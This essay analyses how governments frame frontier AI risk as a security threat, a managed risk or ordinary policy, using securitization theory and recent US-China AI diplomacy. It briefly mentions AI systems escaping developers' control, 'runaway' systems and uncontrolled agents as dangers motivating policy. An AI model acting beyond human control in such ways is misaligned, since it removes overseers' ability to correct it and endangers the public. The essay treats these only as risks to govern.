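# Presenting AI risk as a matter of safety and risk management instead of a security threat in international cooperation

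## Security issue, risk or ordinary policy question: the basic ideas

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raises dangers that cross borders. People could use such systems to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and some researchers fear that developers could lose control of the systems. Governments disagree about how to describe these dangers when they seek other governments' help in reducing them. Some officials present AI as a question of national survival against a rival power. Others present it as a hazard that regulators and engineers can manage, much as they manage faults in nuclear reactors. AI can also remain an ordinary policy question, which a legislature weighs against jobs, growth and other priorities.

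How an issue is described influences which ministries take charge, how much they keep secret, and whether a rival state looks like a possible partner in reducing the danger or like the danger itself. Scholars of international relations have studied in detail how issues come to be described in the language of security, a process they call securitization.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

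Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call them and their collaborators the Copenhagen School. Traditional security studies dealt mostly with military force and treated threats as facts that an analyst could observe. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept the traditional idea that security is about survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they instead studied how people come to regard a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue as an urgent matter of life and death.

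Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The speaker, called the securitizing actor, is usually a head of government, a minister or someone else with authority. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing said to need protection, such as a state, a population or humanity. An audience, such as a parliament or the voting public, accepts or refuses the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can use the claimed threat to justify extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of rights, that normal rules would not allow. If the audience refuses it, the speaker has tried to securitize the issue but has not succeeded. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reduces this to questions a reader can ask about any speech: security for whom,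 from what, and by whom?

*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the research by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, opens with the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Bush was the speaker, the United States was the referent object, Iraqi weapons were the threat, and war was the measure. In Britain, Tony Blair did not win over the public, but he got Parliament's formal agreement, and that was enough. A speaker may therefore face several audiences, and the most important is the one with the power to authorize action.

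The invading armies found no such stockpile. A successful securitization shows that an audience found a claim persuasive, but the claim may still be false. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American texts about AI, that success does not imply that the issue endangers a state's survival. An audience can also dismiss a danger that later turns out to be real. Neither alarm nor indifference from governments therefore proves whether AI is dangerous or safe, and either conclusion needs evidence about the systems.

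Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, argued that calling something a security problem is an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. Saying "I promise" makes the promise, and a state representative who calls something a security problem thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The claim has force because a state that does not survive cannot deal with any other question. Wæver took this logic from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that each side in a war drives the other towards the extreme. Wæver argued that the same pattern of challenge, defence and escalation carries over when politicians apply security language to other fields. He also noted that people in power can use this language to gain control over an issue for their own purposes.

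The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate, and Balzacq and colleagues point out that researchers have no clear way to assess resonance. A change in policy is one possible sign, but policies change gradually. A minister's alarming speech about AI is therefore an attempt at securitization. The legislature's later decisions about what to fund, forbid or excuse are better evidence than the speech of whether the attempt worked.

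### Moving an issue back into ordinary politics

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political bargaining. Lene Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, distinguishes politicized issues, which governments decide on, fund and debate in public, from non-politicized issues, which the state does not deal with at all. She suggests using the word desecuritization only for the move into public debate. If governments desecuritized AI in this sense, AI policy would still involve laws, budgets and heated opposition.

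The Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization as the "long-range option" for reasons that go back to the Cold War. Wæver developed his ideas while thinking about Europe between 1960 and 1990, when communist governments could treat pressure for reform as a threat to the state. He wanted dissidents to be able to change their societies without provoking that response, and he thought détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, gave them room to do so. More generally, treating an issue as an emergency sorts people into friends and enemies, and it lets a government withhold the information citizens would need to judge whether the emergency should end.

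Wæver accepted limits to this preference, because some prospects are so bad that a responsible person should securitize "in order to block the worst". In one of his examples, supporters of European integration presented a return of Europe's own wars as the threat, which prevented many local quarrels in which neighbours would have portrayed one another as enemies. He offered no general rule for recognizing such cases, because he thought that every political situation is unique and demands a choice for which someone must take responsibility.

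Jef Huysmans, another security theorist, objects that the preference for desecuritization is managerial rather than genuinely political or ethical. Hansen disagrees, but she grants that officials who turn an issue into a purely technical one remove it from public bargaining, just as an emergency does. She distinguishes four forms of desecuritization, which differ in how much open politics they restore. An AI standard written by a committee of engineers would not treat AI as an emergency, but it could still settle contestable questions with little public scrutiny.

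A government also cannot desecuritize AI just by announcing it, because an official who declares that AI is no longer a threat keeps people thinking about threats. Officials have to start discussing and handling the issue in other terms. One option is what Olaf Corry calls riskification, which means presenting an issue as a set of conditions that make harm possible and that long-term governance and precaution can manage.

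### Two texts about AI

Many warnings about AI concern everyone rather than one country. The Copenhagen School uses the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale above the state, for example with humanity as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver (2009) developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* to explain how one very large threat claim can organize many national ones beneath it.

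The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization, published a warning of this sort on 30 May 2023. In the one-sentence statement, included in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities. Leaders of Meta did not sign. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organizers hoped to open up discussion.

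The referent object here is humanity, since extinction happens to a species. The threat is AI itself, and no country is blamed. The measure is less clear, because the signatories asked for priority and only hinted at what that would involve by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was slightly more specific in the release, calling for global action and the same level of effort that had gone into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

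Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as macrosecuritization based on threat, because it names an existential danger and places AI beside problems that have called for exceptional responses. That reading is defensible but a little strong, since the signatories wrote of risks, named no enemy and did not ask anyone to suspend a rule. The statement would also work well as the opening of a proposal for patient risk management.

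A year and a half later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, described AI very differently. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The Commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the secretary of defense to give items that AI depends on a "DX rating", which gives a project national priority. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

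In this case the referent object is American economic and military leadership. The Commission's chapter on emerging technologies presents China's rapid technological progress as the threat, and the measure is a race backed by state money. The Commission treats AI, which the signatories of 2023 saw as the danger, as the goal of that race. Neither of the two actions it specified for the programme concerns the safety of whatever system wins.

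In the theory's terms, the recommendation was an attempt at securitization, with Congress as the audience. The political mood was favourable. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

### Costly restraint

Describing an issue as a threat can prompt a state to act, since it helps to release funding and shorten debate. It can also turn the state against a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on work by Sears, who argues that when national security dominates the debate, rivalry pushes great powers to put their own power ahead of humanity's survival. Sears regards this as the main reason past attempts at macrosecuritization failed. Humanity, unlike a nation, also has no clear outsider against which to define itself, and no parliament that could accept the claim that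 it faces a threat and authorize measures in response.

National security thinking does not always lead to a race, though. Much depends on whether officials fear the technology or the competitor more. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may require developers to build in safeguards, which would also protect people abroad. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States ended its biological weapons programme to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries, and the risk of biological attack fell for everyone.

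Calmer language has a different weakness. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks supports more lasting and more cooperative responses than identifying threats. Their evidence is an analysis of how officials, scientists and journalists talk in twenty-five American texts, which cannot show that anyone cooperated as a result. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Such rules fit within normal politics, and drug makers and aviation companies already follow similar ones. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede, against their own conclusion, that they think a regime in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. If they are right, calm language might secure the less demanding measures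 but fail when a company or a government had to give up something it badly wanted.

The test for any way of presenting AI risk is therefore whether it leads to costly restraint, which means giving up something valuable, such as a training run, a release, a market or a military advantage, in order to lower a risk. Signing the 2023 statement does not count by itself, because it did not oblige the heads of the AI companies to give up any product or computing power. The Commission's programme would cost a great deal, but it does not count either, because the money would go towards developing AI faster. The Commission also proposed stronger export controls to limit China's access to advanced technologies. American firms can lose a market through such controls, but this is not costly restraint where the purpose is to keep a competitor behind.

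A company shows restraint when it shelves a model it could have sold because the model might cause harm, but not when it holds a model back because it works badly. Anyone who credits that restraint to treating AI risk as a safety matter rather than a security threat still has to show that the framing caused it. The company may have stopped for fear of a lawsuit, just as a state that gives up a weapon may have found it too expensive.

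## How a threat is restated as a risk

Before Corry, several writers on security argued that risk was effectively the new security. On their account, talk of risk extends securitization because exceptional measures become permanent and governments use them against dangers that are only hypothetical or that threaten nobody's survival. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued instead that presenting something as a risk is a different act from presenting it as a threat, with its own rules, advantages and dangers. In his view, scholars who call both securitization lose the precision that made the Copenhagen School's theory useful.

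Corry distinguishes threat-based security from riskification by the kind of cause each addresses. Threat-based security deals with direct causes, which produce the harm, as when an intruder locks a hospital out of its records. Riskification deals with constitutive causes, or conditions of possibility, which are features of the situation that allow the harm to happen, such as the hospital's dependence on a single network and its lack of backup copies. Corry calls riskification a "second-order" security politics because it addresses these conditions rather than the danger itself.

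### From defence to governance

*Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a dissertation that treats the European Union's AI policy as a case of riskification, sets out the concept element by element. Corry keeps the referent object but changes what endangers it, what officials do about it, and for how long.

Restating a threat as a risk shifts attention from the threat itself to the conditions that make harm possible. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) describes a threat as a concrete danger with a clear source and time frame, which calls for urgent action. A risk may come from many sources at some uncertain point in the future, and officials often have no direct response to it. They cannot repel a harm that has no identifiable source yet, but they can look for the weaknesses that would allow it to happen.

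Governance takes the place of defence, and officials govern the referent object itself. A government defending a town against an army tries to keep the town as it is, but one managing the town's flood risk changes it by deciding where people may build and how large the drains must be. Morsut and Engen quote Corry on programmes of permanent change that aim at "boosting governance-capacity of the valued referent object itself". In Lingevičius's summary, the referent object becomes a "governance-object", and its safety depends largely on its own characteristics.

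Precaution replaces emergency measures. Taking precautions means acting before anyone has proved that harm will follow, often by leaving a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry far more than the heaviest traffic they expect. A state of emergency is supposed to end when the enemy is beaten, but precautions like this have no natural end date, because the bridge needs its margin for as long as people drive over it.

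The theory has two gaps that matter for international cooperation. First, Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not identify who does the riskifying. Securitization has a recognizable speaker and audience, while riskification may happen over years in committees and agencies, without any moment when an audience clearly accepts it. That makes it hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Second, none of Corry's elements covers other states. Lingevičius had to add "international engagement" as an element because policymakers treat AI risks as matters of geopolitical rivalry. Under Corry's theory, a government can therefore handle AI as a risk at home without having decided whether a rival is a partner.

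### One hospital, three descriptions

Mark Rhinard and colleagues compared threat, risk and normal politics in a 2024 article on how countries adapt to climate change. The table below follows the version that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for AI.

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker claims | Something will directly harm a valued referent object and endangers its existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adapt and modify the object |
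| What the speaker demands | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience of the referent object | The greatest possible benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
| What the claim justifies | Exceptional measures in the name of survival, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Accepting less of one good in order to have more of another |

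Suppose a company in a rival state develops a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. A defence minister might say that the rival now holds a weapon that can close the country's hospitals. Intelligence agencies would be the natural choice to take charge, and they would keep what they knew about the model secret. The government would try to slow the rival down, probably by restricting exports of computer chips, and would want a comparable model for retaliation. Officials would find it very hard to justify telling the rival which hospital software is easy to break into, even if both countries' hospitals use the same software and criminals could attack either.

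A health minister might describe the same model as a hazard and start from the conditions that would let an intrusion hurt a patient. Perhaps hospitals run old, unpatched software, connect their infusion pumps to the same network as their office computers, or have no way to work on paper for a day. Perhaps developers are allowed to release a model without testing its ability to carry out intrusions. The minister's programme would set deadlines for patching, separate the networks, make staff practise working without computers and require tests before release. It would also include a safety margin. If experts thought that real damage would begin once a model succeeded in half of its test intrusions, the regulator might block release at one in ten (both figures are invented). Foreign officials could copy most of this programme, and exchanging test methods with them would look like ordinary professional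 contact.

A finance minister might see the model as a product rather than a weapon or a special hazard. A model that finds weaknesses in networks also helps hospitals fix those weaknesses, and the money for new networks could pay for nurses instead. This minister would compare costs with benefits, perhaps make developers pay for damage their models cause, and perhaps accept a few days of disruption a year because the product is useful.

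The health minister and the finance minister both work through ordinary laws and budgets, but they differ in whether other benefits can outweigh the danger. In normal politics, officials weigh the danger against every other good, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A precautionary rule gives the danger priority up to the limit that the regulator has set, so a developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model would be very profitable. If the legislature lets developers bargain about the limit case by case, the issue has in effect returned to normal politics, even if officials describe it differently.

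All three ministers could be right about the facts. The rival owns the model, the networks are fragile and money is limited. Each minister's wording draws attention to different facts and makes some policies look natural, but it does not compel anyone to adopt them. A government that spoke of a rival's weapon could still pay for hospital backups. The facts also limit the choice of wording. If an attack were already under way, a ten-year programme to replace software would do little for the patients, and the country would need people who could stop the intruder that night.

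The example also shows that risk language may not lead AI developers to make sacrifices. Riskification directs governance at the referent object, so most of the health minister's programme falls on the hospitals, which replace software, retrain staff and buy equipment. The company that built the model might give up nothing, since officials could carry out a thorough programme without anyone cancelling a training run or delaying a release. Corry's concept allows officials to count the untested release of models among the conditions that make harm possible, as the health minister does, but does not require them to. Hospitals are usually easier to regulate than a foreign AI company, so a government with little leverage has a reason to leave the developer out.

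### What American officials have written

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages using a list of thirty codes, including "risk", "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They treated urgent calls to action and explicit talk of security threats as signs of the threat logic, and references to underlying causes of harm, everyday dangers and conventional regulation as signs of the risk logic.

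The clearest contrast in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's analysis is between President Biden's 2023 executive order and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In the executive order, "regulation" accounted for 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" for 1.60%. In the Commission's report, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in that report. The share for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress. Two of the twenty-five texts fitted neither logic. One of these, a 2024 State Department text, mentioned no threat, no future risk and nothing in need of protection.

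The study offers two explanations for the differences. Security bodies may speak of adversaries because dealing with adversaries is their job, while the White House and civilian departments have regulatory tools and describe problems those tools can address. The party in power may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive, because a 2019 order by Trump stresses protecting America's advantage in AI, while one he issued in 2020 is much closer to the language of risk.

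These counts are fairly good evidence that American officials have used different vocabularies. They are weaker evidence that the officials followed different logics, because the two documents had different purposes and are four years apart. An executive order sets out what agencies should regulate, so a coder will find plenty of regulation in it, while a commission on national security will write about armed forces.

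The counts also cannot support the study's conclusion about lasting cooperation, because officials in another state might have read the same words as an invitation, a trick or a matter of no interest. To support the conclusion, a researcher would need to find pairs of similar problems that governments had described differently, then compare what other states agreed to and whether they kept to it.

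The conclusion rests on a reasonable theoretical argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hold that risk language suits the interests of many states because it lets them take a danger seriously without keeping everyone in constant urgency. But they say such a policy can work only if governments build trust in one another and manage risks in a transparent and standardized way. If trust has to come first, calm language may be a result of good relations rather than a cause of them, and finding the two together would not show which produced the other.

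### Whether riskification counts as desecuritization

Scholars who use Corry's concept disagree about whether it is a form of securitization. Corry says that risk politics is not an instance of securitization, though he calls it a kind of security politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write of "risk-based securitization". In *Variations of riskification*, a study of how four European cities prepare for climate change, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) call risk-oriented thinking a "softer" version of securitization. They place it on a scale between normal policymaking, such as education policy, and the full emergency treatment that the Copenhagen School described.

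Riskification can take an issue out of emergency treatment. The health minister in the hospital example, for instance, needs neither secrecy nor an enemy. But riskification does not by itself return the issue to ordinary political bargaining, because the issue keeps a special status. Other interests may not bargain away its safety margin, and experts often decide how large that margin should be. Riskification is therefore not desecuritization, although it can be a step towards it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose roughly this course for AI, in which governments start treating it as a risk instead of a threat now and move to conventional policymaking over the long term.

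The effect of calling AI a hazard also depends on how a government described it before. The change reduces alarm if the government used to call AI a rival's weapon, but increases it if the government used to treat AI as a question of jobs and growth. If both governments passed the same testing law, it would come as a relief in the first country, while opponents in the second could fairly complain that officials had brought security thinking into a field that had managed without it.

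Corry's decision to keep the two concepts apart seems better. If every precaution counts as securitization, building codes and food inspections become security measures and the word no longer tells us much. In *The collective securitisation of climate change*, Morsut and Rhinard (2025) warn that researchers in their field who adopt a broad definition risk counting any new practice as securitization. Their solution is to keep the broad term but measure threat-oriented and risk-oriented versions of it separately, which preserves most of what Corry wanted.

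### The charge that risk talk makes insecurity permanent

*Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007) gives reasons to doubt that treating a danger as a risk is gentler than treating it as a security threat. It examines the "war on terror" that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments believed that another attack could be catastrophic and that nobody could calculate its likelihood. Ordinary risk management weighs how likely a harm is against how bad it would be, so it is of little use when the likelihood is unknown. Aradau and van Munster argue that a precautionary approach to risk took over, in which governments had to avoid the catastrophe "at all costs".

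The precautions Aradau and van Munster describe include the profiling of populations, wider surveillance, measures aimed at Muslim communities, the indefinite detention of terrorist suspects in Britain, and the invasion of Iraq, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka also use to introduce securitization. Aradau and van Munster interpret the war as part of a system for governing an uncertain future, in which a government acts without waiting for certainty. If an invasion can count as a precaution, calling a policy precautionary does very little to guarantee that its measures will be restrained.

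Surveillance spreads when a government tries to control an attack's conditions of possibility, meaning whatever might make the attack possible, instead of watching a known enemy. Almost anyone could contribute to an attack, so the government has no obvious place to stop looking. In the hospital example, one such condition is that members of the public can use a capable model, and a regulator might conclude that developers should record and inspect everything their customers type. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells otherwise favour the language of risk, but they draw on Aradau and van Munster to concede that it creates a diffuse and continuing insecurity in public and private life and encourages people to monitor themselves. Barquet and colleagues warn that presenting dangers as being everywhere may lead to exceptional measures for controlling whole populations, with less public attention than an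 open emergency would attract.

The objection is strongest where people are the source of danger. Counter-terrorism officials look for dangerous people, so learning more about the risk means learning more about individuals. Engineers who worry that a system will fail can watch the system instead. Officials could check hospital networks and test models before release without learning anything about a patient or a customer. The objection therefore applies more to efforts to stop people from misusing AI than to efforts to prevent accidents or keep developers from losing control of a system. Security language could also lead to surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a government might turn to mass surveillance where securitization had become deeply rooted.

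Permanent risk management can be acceptable. Hospital networks will always need repairs, and most people do not feel insecure because someone inspects lifts every year. Emergencies can also last a long time, and they give governments more reason to hide what they are doing. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as risk-based measures, describing them as serious interventions that the public generally saw as legitimate because authorities explained them openly. Openness is an advantage, but the example supports risk language less than it seems to. A lockdown keeps healthy people from leaving their homes, which many readers would call an extraordinary measure even if openness made it more acceptable.

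The objection still applies to catastrophic harm. If a harm is bad enough and nobody can say how likely it is, the demand for precaution has no upper limit. It then begins to resemble the claim Wæver found in the language of security, that any means necessary may be used. Some warnings about AI describe a harm of this size. A safety margin stays within normal law only if someone can say how large it should be and what burdens it may impose. For AI, that depends partly on whether anyone can estimate how likely the harm is.

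### When the two languages mix

Officials usually mix the language of threat with the language of risk. Morsut and Rhinard collected 388 documents on climate change and adaptation from 1972 to 2023, 219 from the United Nations and 169 from the European Union, and also interviewed officials. They found that the UN first approached the subject through long-term risk management and that the EU adopted much of this approach. The EU then occasionally brought threat-based language back into the UN. A move from threat to risk can therefore be reversed by what another organization says.

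Documents on AI show the same mixture. Biden's order, the most regulatory document in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's main comparison, speaks of "national security dangers". Their counts also show that the word "risk" does not reliably indicate a regulatory approach. The codes for regulation and risk appeared together 66 times, and those for regulation and threat only 7 times, which fits the theory. But militarization appeared with risk 27 times and with threat 11 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" across the texts, so relative to its frequency, it appeared with militarization nearly as often as "threat" did. In Beijing in 2024, an international group of scientists combined the two logics in one statement, which warned that unsafe AI might pose existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes and proposed research and a "prudent international governance regime". Ulloa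 Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as macrosecuritization based on risk.

A defender of Corry can reply that threat and risk are ideal types, which help an analyst describe a mixture even if no official document matches either exactly. Morsut and Rhinard offer a practical way to do this. They look at the language, at whether technical experts or political leaders with military resources gain authority, and at which tools officials use. Assessment tables and guidelines point to risk management, while military instruments point to defence. A speech about hospitals might mention a hostile power in every paragraph, but if the resulting law gives the job to network engineers and pays for repairs, the government has mostly treated the matter as a risk. A calmly worded paper about "risk" can also end up treating the matter as a threat, if it gives the intelligence services new powers.

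This reply keeps the concepts usable, but it does not show that calm language works by itself. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of global climate politics, argues that everyday risk management depends on apocalyptic claims because these claims give legitimacy to the officials who carry it out. It also finds that the claims rarely lead to exceptional measures and mostly lead to more risk management. If AI works in the same way, warnings of catastrophe help sustain patient regulation more than they compete with it, and a government that dropped the warnings might lose support for the regulation.

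Barquet and colleagues' findings in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen are consistent with that worry. Officials in all four cities treated climate adaptation largely as a technical matter of measuring, modelling and monitoring. This approach took the politics out of the subject and came with limited urgency, which the researchers think may hold back more ambitious changes. A health minister who spoke only of software updates and test procedures might get the updates, since few people object to them. Persuading a developer to withhold a profitable model would probably require some alarm about harm to patients, which the minister would have to keep from turning into alarm about the rival.

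## Four ways an issue leaves the security agenda

If a health minister wants the public to be alarmed about patients but not about a rival state, announcing that the rival is harmless will not work. The announcement would keep people thinking about a threat, and one bad incident would refute it.

In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Hansen argues that people come to see the other side differently by treating it differently, not by first agreeing that something has stopped being dangerous and then no longer talking about danger. For example, officials who compare test results with their Chinese counterparts every month are treating China as a colleague, at least in testing, even if their minister never mentions it.

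She found four patterns of desecuritization in earlier research: change through stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing. They are ideal types, and a real case may combine them. Her 2011 article does not discuss AI, so any application of her scheme to AI is an interpretation, and someone else could classify the same events differently.

### Change through stabilization

Rivals who cannot settle their conflict can still agree to live with it. Each recognizes the other as legitimate, and both stop describing every dispute as a question of survival. The conflict remains in the background, but they compete by safer means.

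Hansen's example is détente, the case for which Wæver designed the concept. In the late 1980s Wæver wrote that "The East-West conflict is not a conflict to be solved", and proposed managing it through a culture of non-violent conflict. He thought political change was possible only if each side felt that the other accepted its position, so stability had to come first. In the Helsinki process, a series of East-West conferences on European security, Western governments and activists spoke of détente and human rights partly to reassure communist leaders that their societies could change without endangering the state.

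American and Chinese dealings over AI in 2026 fit this pattern better than the other three. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that later meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts, which is roughly what détente means.

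The presidents also agreed to hold formal talks on AI. An earlier round, before Trump returned to office, had run through diplomatic and scientific channels. According to a commentary from Fudan University, trade negotiators did most of the coordinating this time because they already met often and had a stable channel. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired the first dialogue in September, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

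The two governments gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their announcements together, and they match almost word for word apart from the name. The American text has a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but an official Chinese account of the presidents' next meeting, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), still refers to artificial intelligence.

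The two governments' different names for the dialogue are probably harmless. Wæver argued after the Cold War that great powers could avoid conflict by holding different but compatible ideas of Europe. Similarly, Trump can use his term for the dialogue without Beijing having to adopt it. The difference would matter if the governments had different incidents in mind. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude a fairly ordinary program that shut down a hospital. The White House seems to use the word for AI in general, so this misunderstanding is unlikely, but a written list of reportable incidents would remove the doubt.

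Neither government has published such a list. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted that the White House had not said how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident it would be used for. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

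In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the United States and China to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Without a domestic reporting requirement, officials in Washington could pass on only what companies chose to disclose.

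Both governments have kept the talks going since September. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of "new areas of risk management" and expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. UDN reported that the two governments had set the second dialogue for 27 November.

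Bessent also told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own, as Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This restraint would be a sacrifice if both sides kept to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so that they can act faster than their adversaries. They would lose some of that speed if a person had to approve each major decision.

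One side's finance minister described the understanding on television, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have not yet decided which operations count as major.

The rest of the programme is less demanding. Comparing test methods does not require a company to withhold a model that fails the tests, and a warning about an incident comes after something has gone wrong. Such contacts, like joint work on technical standards, may make later restraint easier, but so far the dialogue has not led either country to give up a training run, a release or a market.

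Hansen considers conservatism the main weakness of stabilization. Détente required Western governments to respect the security interests of regimes that many people thought illegitimate. Wæver advised them not to support opposition movements directly, and he knew critics could accuse him of defending the status quo. An AI détente would similarly favour the two governments and the companies already in the lead. A runaway system could harm hospitals in other countries, whose governments take no part in a bilateral dialogue.

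Wæver accepted this conservatism because he wanted stability to create room for political struggle at home. In the case of AI, a calmer relationship might help people who want stricter domestic rules, because it would weaken their opponents' accusation that they are helping the rival to win. The evidence that this has happened in the United States is poor. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint cites a Fox News report from the week of the Shenzhen meeting in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

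A stabilized conflict can also return. Hansen describes how disputes over Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries faded from the security agenda. Some observers thought governments had solved them, while others thought the calm depended on both sides continuing to accommodate each other. Events in early 2011 seemed to support the second view. Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad, and Slovakia took this as a nationalist move. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see a similarly "fragile US-China detente", which new American restrictions on AI chips and political changes in Washington could strain.

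### Replacement

In Hansen's second pattern, one threat leaves the security agenda as another enters it. Her examples come from research on Turkey, which stopped framing its relations with Syria and Iran as security issues while it began to frame northern Iraq as one. The security theorist Andreas Behnke thinks a new threat always replaces the old one, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. Hansen does not claim this, and lists several theorists who think the replacement can be avoided. Her examples of rearticulation include a border dispute that ended without either side finding a new enemy.

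A government that wants to work with a rival on AI can point to a danger they share, such as terrorists, criminals or AI systems that nobody controls. Bessent did something like this before the September summit. According to Arab 48, he said the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about risks, including cyberattacks by non-state groups and uncontrolled behaviour by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He did not present these dangers as substitutes for the Chinese threat, and American policy has treated them as additions to it. TechRadar reports that in November he was still arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

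If the United States and China did make the exchange, Hansen would ask whether the new threat changed the kind of politics involved or only replaced one enemy with another. Terrorists and criminals would mostly be replacement enemies, and governments have used the fight against them to justify the surveillance and detention that Aradau and van Munster describe. Focusing on them can also turn attention back to the rival, because states disagree about who is a terrorist and criminals operate from some state's territory. If a gang attacked American hospitals from Chinese territory, American politicians would soon ask why Beijing had not stopped it.

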